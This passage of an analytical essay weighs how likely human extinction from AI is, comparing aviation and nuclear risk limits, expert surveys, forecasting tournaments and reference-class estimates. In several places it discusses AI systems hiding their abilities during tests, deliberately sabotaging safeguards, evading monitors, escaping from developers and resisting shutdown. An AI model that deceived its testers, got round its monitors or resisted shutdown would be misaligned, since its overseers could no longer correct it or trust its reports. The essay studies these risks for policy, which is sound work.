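The last row comes from HSE's criterion of one in 5,000 a year for an accident that kills 50 or more. If the permitted probability falls in proportion to the number of deaths, then for 8 billion deaths it is

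1/5,000 × 50/8,000,000,000 = 1.25 × 10⁻¹² a year.

The answer therefore depends almost entirely on the rule. The aviation limits treat the end of humanity like the loss of one airliner. By the Concorde target, the 1% that Hinton called "very foolish" would be only slightly too high. The UK individual limit covers one person's risk of death, regardless of how many others would die at the same time. The scaled limit counts every death equally, but it gives the whole world the allowance that HSE meant for a single industrial site, an average of one death per century. If the world had the allowance of 1,000 such sites, 10% would be 8 million times the limit instead of 8 billion times. Dutch guidance for hazardous sites would make the limit stricter, because it requires an accident with ten times as many deaths to be 100 times rarer. Nobody designed these rules for 8 billion deaths, and they provide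 no basis for choosing between these extrapolations.

The 10% estimate exceeds every limit in the table, so the choice of limit matters only for lower estimates. A risk of one in a million per decade, for example, would meet both aviation limits and the UK individual limit but exceed Russell's limit tenfold. If nearly all the risk falls in the first year of superintelligence, the risk in that year is almost ten times the decade's annual average.

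### Where AI differs from aircraft

Aviation learned much of what it knows by investigating crashes. Higgins's *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation*, first published by The Conversation, reports about 185,000 deaths in civil aviation accidents since powered flight began. In The Straits Times' *AI industry can learn from aviation and nuclear safety*, Jonathan Zhang of the Singapore AI Association hopes that AI can make the same journey much faster because "we already know what the destination looks like". But nobody would be left to investigate human extinction. An airline regulator can also tolerate a small rate of fatal crashes across millions of flights, but extinction can happen only once, so humanity can't average the risk over repeated attempts.

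This difference weakens the evidence for an estimate more than the case for a limit. British and French engineers had a limit for Concorde before it flew. A passenger can also refuse a dangerous flight without planning to take it 1,000 times. If no one can learn from the accident, that is a reason to make the limit stricter.

AI has no fixed design to certify either. Companies train systems whose inner workings they don't understand, and they replace those systems every few months. In *Paris AI Safety Breakfast #1* (Bello, 2024), Russell illustrates the problem with an alternative history of aviation in which companies breed ever larger birds to carry passengers. The birds keep eating the passengers or dropping them in the ocean, so the FAA tells the breeders to come back with "some quantitative guarantees of safety". The breeders can't offer any, because they don't know how the birds work.

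Russell thinks this is the companies' problem. Russell (2024), in *AI*, argues that they chose a technology that doesn't permit confident statements about safety, and that they could build systems from parts they understand instead. His opponents can fairly reply that a limit no current system could meet is a ban on current systems. Russell would probably accept that, but a government that adopts his limit should defend it as a ban, including its drawbacks, and not as a routine safety standard that careful companies will meet.

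Unlike a bolt or a pump, an AI system might cause a failure deliberately if it pursued goals that conflicted with its makers' and understood what its safeguards were for. Aviation's numbers are little help here, because the FAA leaves sabotage out of its probability analysis. Russell told Bello that a system capable of long-term planning might realise it was in a test and hide its abilities. Giving it real access to the world would make the test more realistic, but might cause the disaster the testers wanted to prevent. Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech* (2026), an unsigned summary of a webinar, adds the problem of malicious users, who, unlike earthquakes, search for weak points.

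One reply is that a regulator could follow the FAA's rule for backup channels and assume that AI safeguards fail together unless the company shows that they are independent. Suppose that three monitoring programs each miss one dangerous act in 1,000. If their misses were independent, all three would miss the same act one time in a billion. But if the same trick might fool all of them, the regulator would use one in 1,000. Even that figure is too low if the AI can look for acts that the monitors miss, because the testers measured it on acts they chose themselves.

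### Consent and benefits

Airline passengers accept the risk of flying when they buy a ticket, but almost none of the people whom a superintelligence could kill have agreed to its development. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) describes a taxi driver who asks a passenger travelling with two close relatives whether to jump a rising bridge, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. The passenger declines, but was at least given the choice. Russell has accused technology executives of playing Russian roulette (Bove, 2026, *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race*), but the comparison is if anything too lenient, because a player of Russian roulette risks only his own life.

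Individual consent can't be an absolute requirement, or nobody could fly over a town or build a reactor near one. Societies instead let public bodies decide which risks to impose, and lack of consent is a reason to use HSE's stricter limit for the public. A 10% risk would exceed both limits, since at 1.05% a year it would be about ten times too high even for paid workers. But no public body can agree to a risk on behalf of the whole world. A British inquiry could more or less speak for the people around Sizewell, but a failure of AI control in California might also kill people in Peru.

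The analogies also leave out what people would lose by refusing the risk. A passenger who refuses to board a bus can usually take the next one, but refusing to develop AI might mean losing or delaying new medicines and a great deal of wealth. *Of course the government should regulate AI* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes Altman's argument in October 2026 that "the world should accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology". He was defending lighter regulation in general and did not say that extinction was among the acceptable bad things. The newspaper's columnist objected to letting people like Altman decide how to balance the harms against the benefits.

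Altman's argument has some force when the risk is low. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, generously, that advanced AI would prevent a tenth of these deaths, and that a ten-year delay would remove the extinction risk completely. The delay would then lead to 60 million deaths that AI could have prevented. A 10% chance of losing 8 billion people is an average loss of 800 million lives, so the delay would save far more lives than it lost. At a risk of 0.1%, the average loss is 8 million lives, and the delay would lose more lives than it saved, even though 0.1% in ten years is 10,000 times Russell's limit. These figures are invented and count only people now alive. Anyone who also counts the future generations that extinction would prevent will accept far less risk. Still, benefits can reasonably affect where the limit is set. Under British policy, supporters of AI would have to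 argue that curing most diseases is one of the extraordinary circumstances that excuse a risk above the upper limit.

### Can complex systems meet such limits?

Aviation's safety record might show that enough care can make any complex system safe, or aircraft might be an unusually favourable case. Researchers who study organisations have argued about this since the Three Mile Island accident.

Normal accident theory, which the sociologist Charles Perrow set out in *Normal Accidents* (1984), holds that a system with complex interactions and tight coupling will sooner or later have an accident in which several small failures combine. Interactions are complex when a fault in one part can affect other parts in ways that the designers didn't foresee and the operators can't make out at the time. Coupling is tight when each step follows the last too quickly for anyone to intervene. Perrow called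 these accidents normal because they come from the structure of the system, however rare they are. Extra safety devices may not help, since each one is another part that can interact with the others.

A group at Berkeley that included Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts developed high reliability theory by studying organisations that run dangerous operations with remarkably few accidents, such as air traffic control and the US Navy's aircraft carriers. These organisations trained constantly, had people check one another's work and treated small errors as warnings. On a carrier, even a junior sailor who sees a hazard on the deck can stop a landing. The American nuclear industry adopted similar habits after the Three Mile Island accident, when it created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which experts from each company inspect the others' plants. *There's precedent for regulating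 AI. Look to nuclear power* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) credits the institute with making the industry safer and more profitable, though its author sits on the institute's advisory board.

Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder and set off a sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned the alarm into an order to launch nuclear-armed fighters, and an officer had to stop them on the runway. Sagan concluded that the record of near misses fitted Perrow's theory better. His opponents could answer that the officer stopped the aircraft, and that no accidental nuclear war has happened.

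Neither theory gives a rate. Perrow's claim that disaster will come "sooner or later" is compatible with one disaster in ten years or one in 10,000 years, so it can't show that a limit of one in a billion is out of reach. He counted aircraft among his complex and tightly coupled systems, yet they became extremely safe. But the reliable organisations had advantages that AI companies lack. Their technology changed slowly, they understood it well, and they had plenty of small mistakes to learn from. The MIT Press Reader's *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* explains that even in aviation, an unusual condition can interact with a material in a way that no test covered, and that engineers must account for more of these surprises as the required reliability rises.

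Inspection would also be harder. Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* recommends the nuclear model but acknowledges that nuclear material is easier to count than algorithms, and that a nuclear plant is harder to hide than model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. Peer inspection would probably make AI companies more careful, but it is hard to see how it could show that the risk is below one in 100 million a year.

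### A duty on the developer

Aviation and nuclear power offer AI regulators a clear rule on the burden of proof. A manufacturer must show that its aircraft is safe before it carries passengers, and the FAA does not have to show that it is dangerous. According to Koch, Russell thinks an AI developer should likewise have to show, before release, that the risk of losing control is below a defined threshold. Russell has also described such a rule as "a barrier across the track", which a company may cross only after showing that its system has the necessary safety properties (NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for binding regulation modelled on agencies such as the FAA, though the Los Angeles Times columnist suspects that AI companies mainly welcome rules they have designed themselves.

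The burden of proof matters most when nobody knows the risk, because the companies can then carry on if critics have to prove that superintelligence is dangerous, but must stop if they themselves have to prove that it is safe. Huang's complaint that Hinton's 10% is not grounded on science would not help a manufacturer applying for a certificate, who would need scientific grounds for a much lower number. The rule would have to apply earlier than it does in aviation, however. An uncertified aircraft in a hangar endangers hardly anyone, but a superintelligence might escape from the company testing it, before a rule that only restricted sales took effect.

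The analogy helps much less with estimating the risk. Aviation engineers estimate the probability of a failure from the failure rates of known parts and from diagrams of how those parts depend on one another, and nobody has either for a superintelligence. Asked in his testimony whether there was a scientifically reliable way to put a percentage on the risk, Russell called it the right question and answered with the level of risk he thought people would accept. He said he didn't know how the economist Daron Acemoglu had arrived at a figure of 25%, other than as a best guess. Asked again, he said that estimating the risk was very difficult, partly because nobody understands how the systems work.

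## Who has estimated the probability, and what did they find?

Russell had no method to offer the court for calculating the risk, but many people have estimated its probability without one. Researchers collect these estimates through expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from specialists. Two organisations have done most of this work on AI.

AI Impacts has surveyed machine learning researchers four times, and its 2022 survey was the source of the aircraft comparison in the New York Times. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported the third survey, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes the fourth. The Forecasting Research Institute compares experts with superforecasters, who have a record of high accuracy on short-run questions. Its *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*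 presents a tournament the institute held in 2022. In 2023 the institute brought together a smaller group of people who disagreed strongly about AI, and its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the latest results from its standing panel.

Some forecasts now come from AI systems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) collects them from leading models every week. For *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) put AI Impacts' question to 241 language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots.

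| Source | Date | Who answered | Event | Deadline | Condition | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, in Grace and colleagues | Oct 2023 | 1,321 AI researchers | Extinction or similar loss of human power | None | None | 5% |
| AI Impacts, in Portfolio | Dec 2024 | AI researchers | Same | None | None | 10% |
| Tournament, Forecasting Research Institute | Jun–Oct 2022 | AI experts; superforecasters | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | None | 3%; 0.38% |
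| Collaboration, Forecasting Research Institute | Apr–May 2023 | 11 worried experts; 11 sceptics | Extinction or collapse of civilisation caused by AI | 2100 | None | 20%; 0.12% |
| Panel, Forecasting Research Institute | May–Jun 2026 | Experts | AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of people | 2100 | Slow progress; rapid progress | 2%; 10% |
| Panel, Forecasting Research Institute | May–Jun 2026 | Experts | AI event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | None | 62% |
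| AIRO, Forecasting Research Institute | Sep 2026 | Leading AI models | AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of people | 2050 | None | Under 5% (combined forecast) |
| Kauk | Nov 2026 | 241 language models | Extinction or similar loss of human power | None | None | 10% |

The figures run from 0.12% to 62%, but few of the rows ask the same question.

### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts surveys people who have recently published in leading machine learning conferences and journals. It ran the survey in 2016 and every year from 2022 to 2024, according to its *FAQ*. In 2022 it contacted people who had published at two conferences, and 738 responded. For the next round it added four venues and wrote to 20,066 addresses, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), and 2,778 researchers took part. In December 2024 it invited 19,874 people. About 10% replied, and it kept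 1,580 of them for the analysis. It didn't publish these results until September 2026, and they don't show how researchers have reacted to the events of the past year.

On the general question, the median rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer in round numbers, and few choose 7% or 8%, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when fairly few answers change. The median also leaves out how widely the answers varied. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, gives the quartiles for the latest round as 1%, 10% and 25%, which means a quarter of the researchers gave 1% or less and another quarter gave 25% or more.

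AI Impacts asks people how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similar loss of human power. It uses three versions of the question and gives different versions to different people. In 2023, the median answer was 5% when the question was about future AI advances in general, 10% when the cause was a human inability to control AI, and 5% when the general question was limited to 100 years.

These estimates can't all be right, because losing control of AI is one way in which AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together. Different people answered each version, so no individual contradicted himself, but naming a specific route to disaster seems to have made the disaster feel more likely. Between 38% and 51.4% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance, depending on the version, according to IFLScience's *Many artificial intelligence researchers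 think there's a chance AI could destroy humanity*. In the latest round, the share was 51% for the three versions combined.

Wording has an even bigger effect on dates. In the 2024 round, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked about automating every occupation instead, the date was 2098. AI Impacts can't fully explain the 56-year gap. Anyone who expects catastrophe to follow soon after human-level AI would presumably give a different risk for this century depending on which question they had just answered.

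Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat. That is a fair worry about any survey that suggests a possibility its respondents had not been considering, though it is hard to see how to measure belief in extinction without mentioning it. The percentage scale is a more specific problem. When the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed the public, answers given as "1 in X" were about a million times lower than answers given as percentages. The "1 in X" version included examples of very rare events, which may have lowered the answers, but percentages may raise them, since people rarely use percentages for anything below 1%. One of the institute's staff, writing in a personal capacity, thought that experts and superforecasters would be less susceptible, but an effect a thousand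 times weaker would still change an estimate by a factor of a thousand. Some of the researchers who gave 1% may therefore have meant only "very unlikely".

The survey's response rate in 2024 was 15%, and a commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) argued that researchers who aren't worried about AI may not have opened it. Researchers who gave a probability of at least 10% made up 51% of respondents. If such researchers were twice as likely to respond as the others, they would be only about 34% of everyone invited, and the true median would be below 10%. Nobody knows whether the bias is that large, or whether it raises or lowers the median. The survey team thinks that researchers at the leading AI companies, who publish less than they used to, are probably under-represented, and some of the highest public estimates come from those companies.

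Self-selection can strongly affect survey results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard talk on the subject, using a version of the general question. Before the talk, the median answer fell between 40% and 60%. The organisers had added the condition that AI development would continue "unimpeded", which must account for some of the difference. But the audience had also chosen to attend a talk about AI extinction, so it was not a representative sample.

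A researcher can also assign a 10% chance to extinction without thinking about it much. Portfolio cites a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could write any answer they liked.

### What discussion did and did not change

Survey respondents give their first reactions, and they might agree more if they had months to think and argue. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in its 2022 tournament. According to Rose Hadshar, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts went through four stages of forecasting and debate, with incentives to be accurate and to give persuasive reasons. The experts specialised in AI, nuclear war, biological threats or existential risk in general.

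The median expert gave a 20% chance that a catastrophe from any cause would occur by 2100, killing more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median superforecaster gave 9%. For extinction from any cause, they gave 6% and 1%. Their views differed most on AI. The median superforecaster put extinction from AI at 0.38% and the median AI expert put it at about 3%, which IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* gives as the tournament's figure. The middle 90% of forecasts for extinction from AI ran from about one in a million to 37%, not counting seven people who answered exactly zero.

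The debate changed few minds, even among the most active participants. Some of them later blamed the format. One recalled that feedback on his forecasts often took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten the details, and that his teammates were "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames". About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, according to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. The experts who stayed may have been unusually interested in existential risk. About 42% of the experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that has long treated AI as a major threat.

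People who gave high probabilities of an AI catastrophe also tended to give high probabilities of catastrophe from pandemics and nuclear war. Their forecasts may depend more on a general sense of how fragile the world is than on what they know about neural networks. But the correlation could also be reasonable, since AI might help someone make a biological weapon, and societies that handle one danger badly may handle the others badly too.

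In the 2023 collaboration, eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, spent eight weeks working with eleven worried experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and people in the effective altruism community had recommended the experts. The two groups talked by video call and in writing. The median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median worried participant for 31. At the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

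The two groups still hardly changed their forecasts. The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many of those who changed their forecasts said that the project's arguments weren't the reason.

The Forecasting Research Institute had also asked both groups to look for cruxes, meaning questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments but said that a real demonstration would make them more worried. The worried group would become less so if no such ability appeared. Yet the institute expected one of the top questions to narrow the 22.7-point gap between the groups by only about 1.2 percentage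 points, so both groups could be right about nearly everything that happens before 2030 and still disagree about 2100.

Both groups saw a roughly 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at over 95% of economically relevant mental work. They disagreed about what would happen afterwards. The worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. The sceptics reasoned from how slowly the world usually changes, and the worried group from the extinction of mammoths and other large mammals after a more intelligent species arrived. Eight weeks of discussion can correct mistakes about the evidence, but it is less likely to settle which historical comparison is right.

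The two groups almost agreed when the forecast covered the next thousand years and a much wider set of harms, including large falls in population and very low well-being. The worried group put the probability at 40% and the sceptics at 30%. The sceptics were therefore not confident that AI would turn out well, and many of them found their own forecasts of existential catastrophe worryingly high.

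### How the forecast depends on the speed of progress

The institute surveys the same kinds of people repeatedly through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In the ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, it asked about a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, that kills more than 10% of the people alive at the start of a five-year period. At that threshold, over 800 million people would die today, but most of humanity would survive.

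The panel forecast this under two scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the slow one, AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The median expert's forecasts were:

- slow progress: 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100;
- rapid progress: 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100.

Rapid progress thus raises the estimated risk about fivefold over the longer periods and about twelvefold by 2030. Both optimists and pessimists wrote that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. Some optimists expected smaller disasters to come first and prompt governments to act before anything killed a tenth of the population.

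The 10% figure assumes rapid progress. Without assuming either scenario, the median expert gives 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). If the two scenarios were the only possibilities, and medians combined the way averages do, both figures would imply about a one-in-four chance of rapid progress. An expert who became certain of rapid progress would raise their 2050 figure from 2% to 5% without changing their mind about how dangerous such AI is. A few impressive new models could therefore more than double the panel's headline figure.

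The institute also asked about a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. Forecasts of such an event will be much easier to check than forecasts of extinction. The median expert gave it a 62% chance by the end of 2050, the median superforecaster 70% and the public 35%. Superforecasters were more pessimistic than experts here, so the low extinction figures they gave in 2022 don't seem to come from a general belief that technology is safe. Forecasters most often expected the event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. If it does happen, both experts and superforecasters see an even chance that it happens by 2035. For the median expert, that makes roughly a 31% chance by 2035, and about 15% by 2031.

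They are also hard to reconcile with the MIT AI Risk Initiative's study, the source of the other "10%" in the news in September. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk, using the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see one another's reasons and then revise their answers. The experts gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030. If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 85%. They surely overlap, since one cyberattack could count under several headings, and if they overlapped completely the minimum would fall to 10%. The study also set a lower bar in one respect, since according to IDM it counted civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy as catastrophic even without deaths or financial loss.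 For harm measured in deaths, however, it required a million, while LEAP's 15% covers events with as few as 50. Either the Delphi experts were much more pessimistic than LEAP's, or most of them were thinking about democracy and privacy.

### Asking the machines

The Forecasting Research Institute launched AIRO, its Automated AI Risk Outlook, in September 2026. Every week, several leading AI models each search the web and submit probabilities with a short rationale and their main sources, and the institute combines the answers. The forecasts cover catastrophes from any cause, AI catastrophes, biological and cyber risks, and smaller harms. The models also forecast how the risks would change if AI advanced faster or slower than expected. The institute calls AIRO a supplement to human forecasts and points out that the models can answer a great many questions without fatigue. The models perform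 nearly as well as superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test made of questions whose answers aren't known when the forecasts are submitted, but that doesn't show that they can forecast disasters decades ahead.

*The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) reports early results from AIRO that put the chance of AI killing more than 10% of humanity at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. These estimates are fairly close to the human experts' 0.3% and 2%. AIRO puts the chance of a catastrophe that size from any cause at 8.5% by 2050. A model that searches the web for forecasts of AI catastrophe will easily find the institute's own panel, so its agreement with the experts may come partly from repeating their forecasts.

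In Kauk's study, 241 language models without web access gave a median answer of 10.0% to AI Impacts' general question, and the middle 90% of their answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%. For the human researchers of 2023, the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. About 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk thinks the models were probably repeating an average of what people have written, and warns that their answers may suggest a consensus that doesn't exist. Citing the researchers' 10% and the models' 10% as two pieces of evidence probably counts the same opinions twice.

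The estimates were higher for more expensive models, which tend to be more capable, rising from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. Copying doesn't obviously explain this pattern. The stronger models' estimates might reflect a better understanding of the danger, or they might just reflect more of what worried people write.

### Figures from individuals

After Coxon resigned, the non-profit Palisade Research published interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that one of them, Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about half. Palisade acknowledged that the group wasn't representative, because it had used its own contacts and members of safety teams were over-represented.

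Irving reportedly takes his 50% as the middle of a range from 10% to 90%. The range is a candid expression of near-total uncertainty, but its middle depends on how he calculates it. The middle is 50% if he adds equal amounts, but 30% if he multiplies by equal factors (10, 30, 90), as people often do with quantities that might be off by a factor of several. The result also depends on setting the bottom of the range at 10%, which sceptics dispute. He also gave no deadline for the figure, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026).

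The same work reports a figure of 70% within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, assuming no regulation and no coordinated slowdown. If Williams thought a slowdown had an even chance of happening and would eliminate the risk, his overall figure would be 35%. Neel Nanda of DeepMind said at least 10%, and The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* quotes him calling this "ridiculously high". He was comparing his estimate with an unstated limit, as Hinton did with the bus.

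At an Axios event in September 2025, Amodei said there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which might include a dictatorship or a war that most people survive. The Forecasting Research Institute cites him as having estimated a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades, which is a more specific claim than the one he made.

None of these people has shown how he got from his reasons to his number. Their views are still some evidence, since they have seen the technology up close, but weaker evidence than four independent estimates would be. They have worked in the same few companies and read the same arguments, and journalists went looking for people who were alarmed.

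### How much of the spread is real disagreement?

LEAP asked the same panel several versions of the question, so its results show roughly how much the estimate depends on which version is asked. The median expert considers an AI event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 about 31 times as likely as one that kills a tenth of humanity. Moving the deadline from 2030 to 2100 multiplies the risk of the larger catastrophe by 10 if progress is rapid, and by 25 if it is slow. The speed of progress changes the risk by another factor of five or more. The panel's median forecasts therefore include both 62% and 0.08%, and either could be reported as "the chance of an AI disaster".

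But people also give very different answers to the same question. In AI Impacts' latest round, the upper quartile was 25 times the lower one. Some of this spread probably comes from different readings of the question. The general version of the question sets no deadline, and respondents have to decide how much power humanity must lose to count as disempowered. They must also guess how governments will react. A reader of Hanania's article pointed out that some optimists may expect governments to ban or restrict dangerous AI. Their low forecasts would then be no argument against regulation, because these optimists already assume it will happen.

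The two groups in the 2023 collaboration used the same definition and deadline and understood one another, so the 170-fold or so difference between their estimates reflects real disagreement. However, the institute recruited people because they disagreed, so the difference doesn't measure how divided experts are in general. Part of the dispute may be about when AI will do its harm, since the gap almost disappeared when the groups considered the next thousand years. But that question also included milder harms, and we can't tell from the two medians how much of the agreement came from the longer period and how much from the broader definition.

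Hubinger's figure can be compared with the panel's in the same way. If the median expert's estimate rises steadily from 0.3% in 2030 to 2% in 2050, it is about 0.8% by 2036, when Hubinger's decade ends. His 10% is 12 times as high. If the experts assume rapid progress, their figure for 2036 rises to about 2.2%, and his is 4.5 times as high. Different expectations about the speed of AI progress could therefore explain a factor of about 2.7, and different views of how dangerous fast-moving AI is would have to explain the remaining factor of 4.5. This understates the disagreement, because Hubinger said "more than" 10% and meant the death of everyone, while the experts were forecasting the death of at least one person in ten.

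## Can it be worked out from past events or a chain of premises?

Most people who gave estimates in surveys and interviews did not show how they reached them. A forecaster can work out an estimate by counting how often similar disasters have happened, or by splitting the catastrophe into steps, giving each step a probability and multiplying the probabilities.

### Counting past catastrophes

In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt took lists of wars, famines, epidemics, forced labour and natural disasters, and divided each death toll by the world population of the time. Since 1500, eleven events have killed at least 1% of humanity in less than a decade, a rate of about 2% a year. Events ten times as deadly happened about a tenth as often, so Steinhardt puts the rate for a disaster that kills 10% of humanity at 0.2% a year, or about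 5% over 25 years.

This figure is fairly close to the forecasts. At 0.2% a year, the chance of such a disaster between 2022 and 2100 is about 14%. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, which defined the disaster slightly more strictly, the median superforecaster said 9% and the median expert 20%.

But all eleven events were wars, famines or epidemics, so the record gives a rate for familiar disasters and none for AI. To estimate the risk from AI, Steinhardt asks what past disasters had in common. Apart from large natural events, the causes were organisms that multiplied among victims with no defences, and groups of people acting together. AI can copy itself, and developers could train many copies to cooperate. However, none of the many technologies people have invented has directly caused a disaster on this scale. Weighing these points, he adds 10% for AI to the 5% from history,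 so two-thirds of his total is his own judgement.

Even the historical 5% depends on measuring time in years. The world economy has doubled as many times since 1900 as in the nineteen centuries before. If disasters kept pace with economic growth, we would expect far more of them per decade now than in the past. Steinhardt doubts that they do, because the decades after 1960 have been unusually calm, but he did not test this in detail.

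If the pattern in his data continued up to the death of everyone, the rate would be 0.02% a year, or 0.2% in ten years. Hubinger's 10% is 50 times as high. This comparison is unreliable because the extrapolation runs far beyond any event in the data. The absence of human extinction from the historical record is also weak evidence that it is rare, since nobody would be alive to read a record that included it.

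### Choosing the past cases

An insurer estimating the chance that a 50-year-old cyclist with high blood pressure will die this year could use the death rate for 50-year-olds, for cyclists or for people with high blood pressure, and would get three different answers. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. The insurer can at least collect data on people with all three traits, whereas no class proposed for superintelligence contains an earlier superintelligence.

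In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff collected several reference classes and worked out what each would imply for artificial general intelligence (AGI) that surpasses humans. The table gives his results for the first fifty years after such AI arrives.

| Reference class | What he counts | Range | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other alleged threats to humanity, such as asteroids | Chance of human extinction | 0 to 0.056% | 0.005% | 0.0004% |
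| Incidents with existing AI | Chance that one kills 8 billion people | 0 to 0.10% | 0.07% | 0.14% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | 1 in 5 billion to 58.5% | 2.3% | 0.06% |
| Earlier threatening inventions | Chance of human extinction | 0.6% to 6.3% | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| Arrival of a much more intelligent species | Share of other species that die out | 0 to 67% | 6.7% | 0.5% |

The highest arithmetic mean is more than 1,200 times the lowest. How much someone worries about AI will depend on whether they compare it to an asteroid, which gives little cause for worry, or to the arrival of humans among the mammoths, which gives a great deal.

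Estimates based on earlier inventions can depend heavily on how people count them. No invention has wiped out humanity, so using the observed frequency as the probability would make extinction impossible. To avoid this, Freitas-Groff starts from a standard assumption about unknown frequencies, under which n inventions without an extinction imply a chance of 0.5/(n + 1) that the next one will cause it. Seven such inventions give about 6%, and 80 give about 0.6%. Someone who counts "explosives" as one invention will get a higher risk than someone who counts gunpowder, dynamite and TNT separately, even though they agree on everything that has happened.

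The species class has a similar difficulty, since the figure depends on which species are counted. About half of all species of large animals died out after humans reached them, which suggests a probability of 50%. But humans are one of eight species of great ape, and the other seven have wiped out no species. Averaged over the great apes, the figure is 6.25%, and over the roughly 450 species of primate it is 0.11%. Whether chimpanzees belong in the class depends on whether they are intelligent in the relevant way, and much of the disagreement about superintelligence is over that question.

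Critics call this exchange of rival classes "reference-class tennis", and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor cite the problem in a broader argument against publishing such probabilities. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the exercise shows which comparison a person must rely on to reach a high or low number. That seems right and useful, but it doesn't settle how much weight each class deserves, and he chose his weights partly by intuition.

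### Two averages that differ 400-fold

For one further class, Freitas-Groff asks what share of the available resources a newly superintelligent species takes over. This share isn't a probability of catastrophe, but it shows most clearly how much the choice of average matters. The results range from less than one in ten billion to 50%, partly because he measures "resources" in several ways. Humans, for instance, use about half of the world's land, but they and their domesticated species make up only 0.016% of the world's living matter. The weighted arithmetic mean of the results is 5.99%, about 400 times the weighted geometric mean of 0.0141%.

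To get an arithmetic mean of two numbers, add them and divide by two. To get a geometric mean, multiply them and take the square root. For 10% and 0.001%, the arithmetic mean is about 5% and the geometric mean is 0.1%. Now make the smaller number a hundred times smaller. The arithmetic mean is still about 5%, because it depends almost entirely on the larger number. The geometric mean falls tenfold to 0.01%, because it counts every factor of ten equally, whether it separates 10% from 1% or one in a billion from one in ten billion. A class that includes a few minute values will therefore have a minute geometric mean. (A single zero would make it zero, so Freitas-Groff replaces zeros with the next smallest value. He also averages odds, which makes little difference when the numbers are small.)

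The right average depends on why the numbers differ. Suppose a doctor says you have one of two diseases, equally likely, and that one kills 10% of patients and the other 0.001%. Your chance of dying is about 5%, the arithmetic mean, and the geometric mean of 0.1% would be far too low. But if two laboratories tried to measure the same death rate, and each might be wrong by a large factor in either direction, the geometric mean would be a sensible compromise. Someone who thinks one of the reference classes is the right guide to AI, but doesn't know which, is in the patient's position and should use the arithmetic mean.

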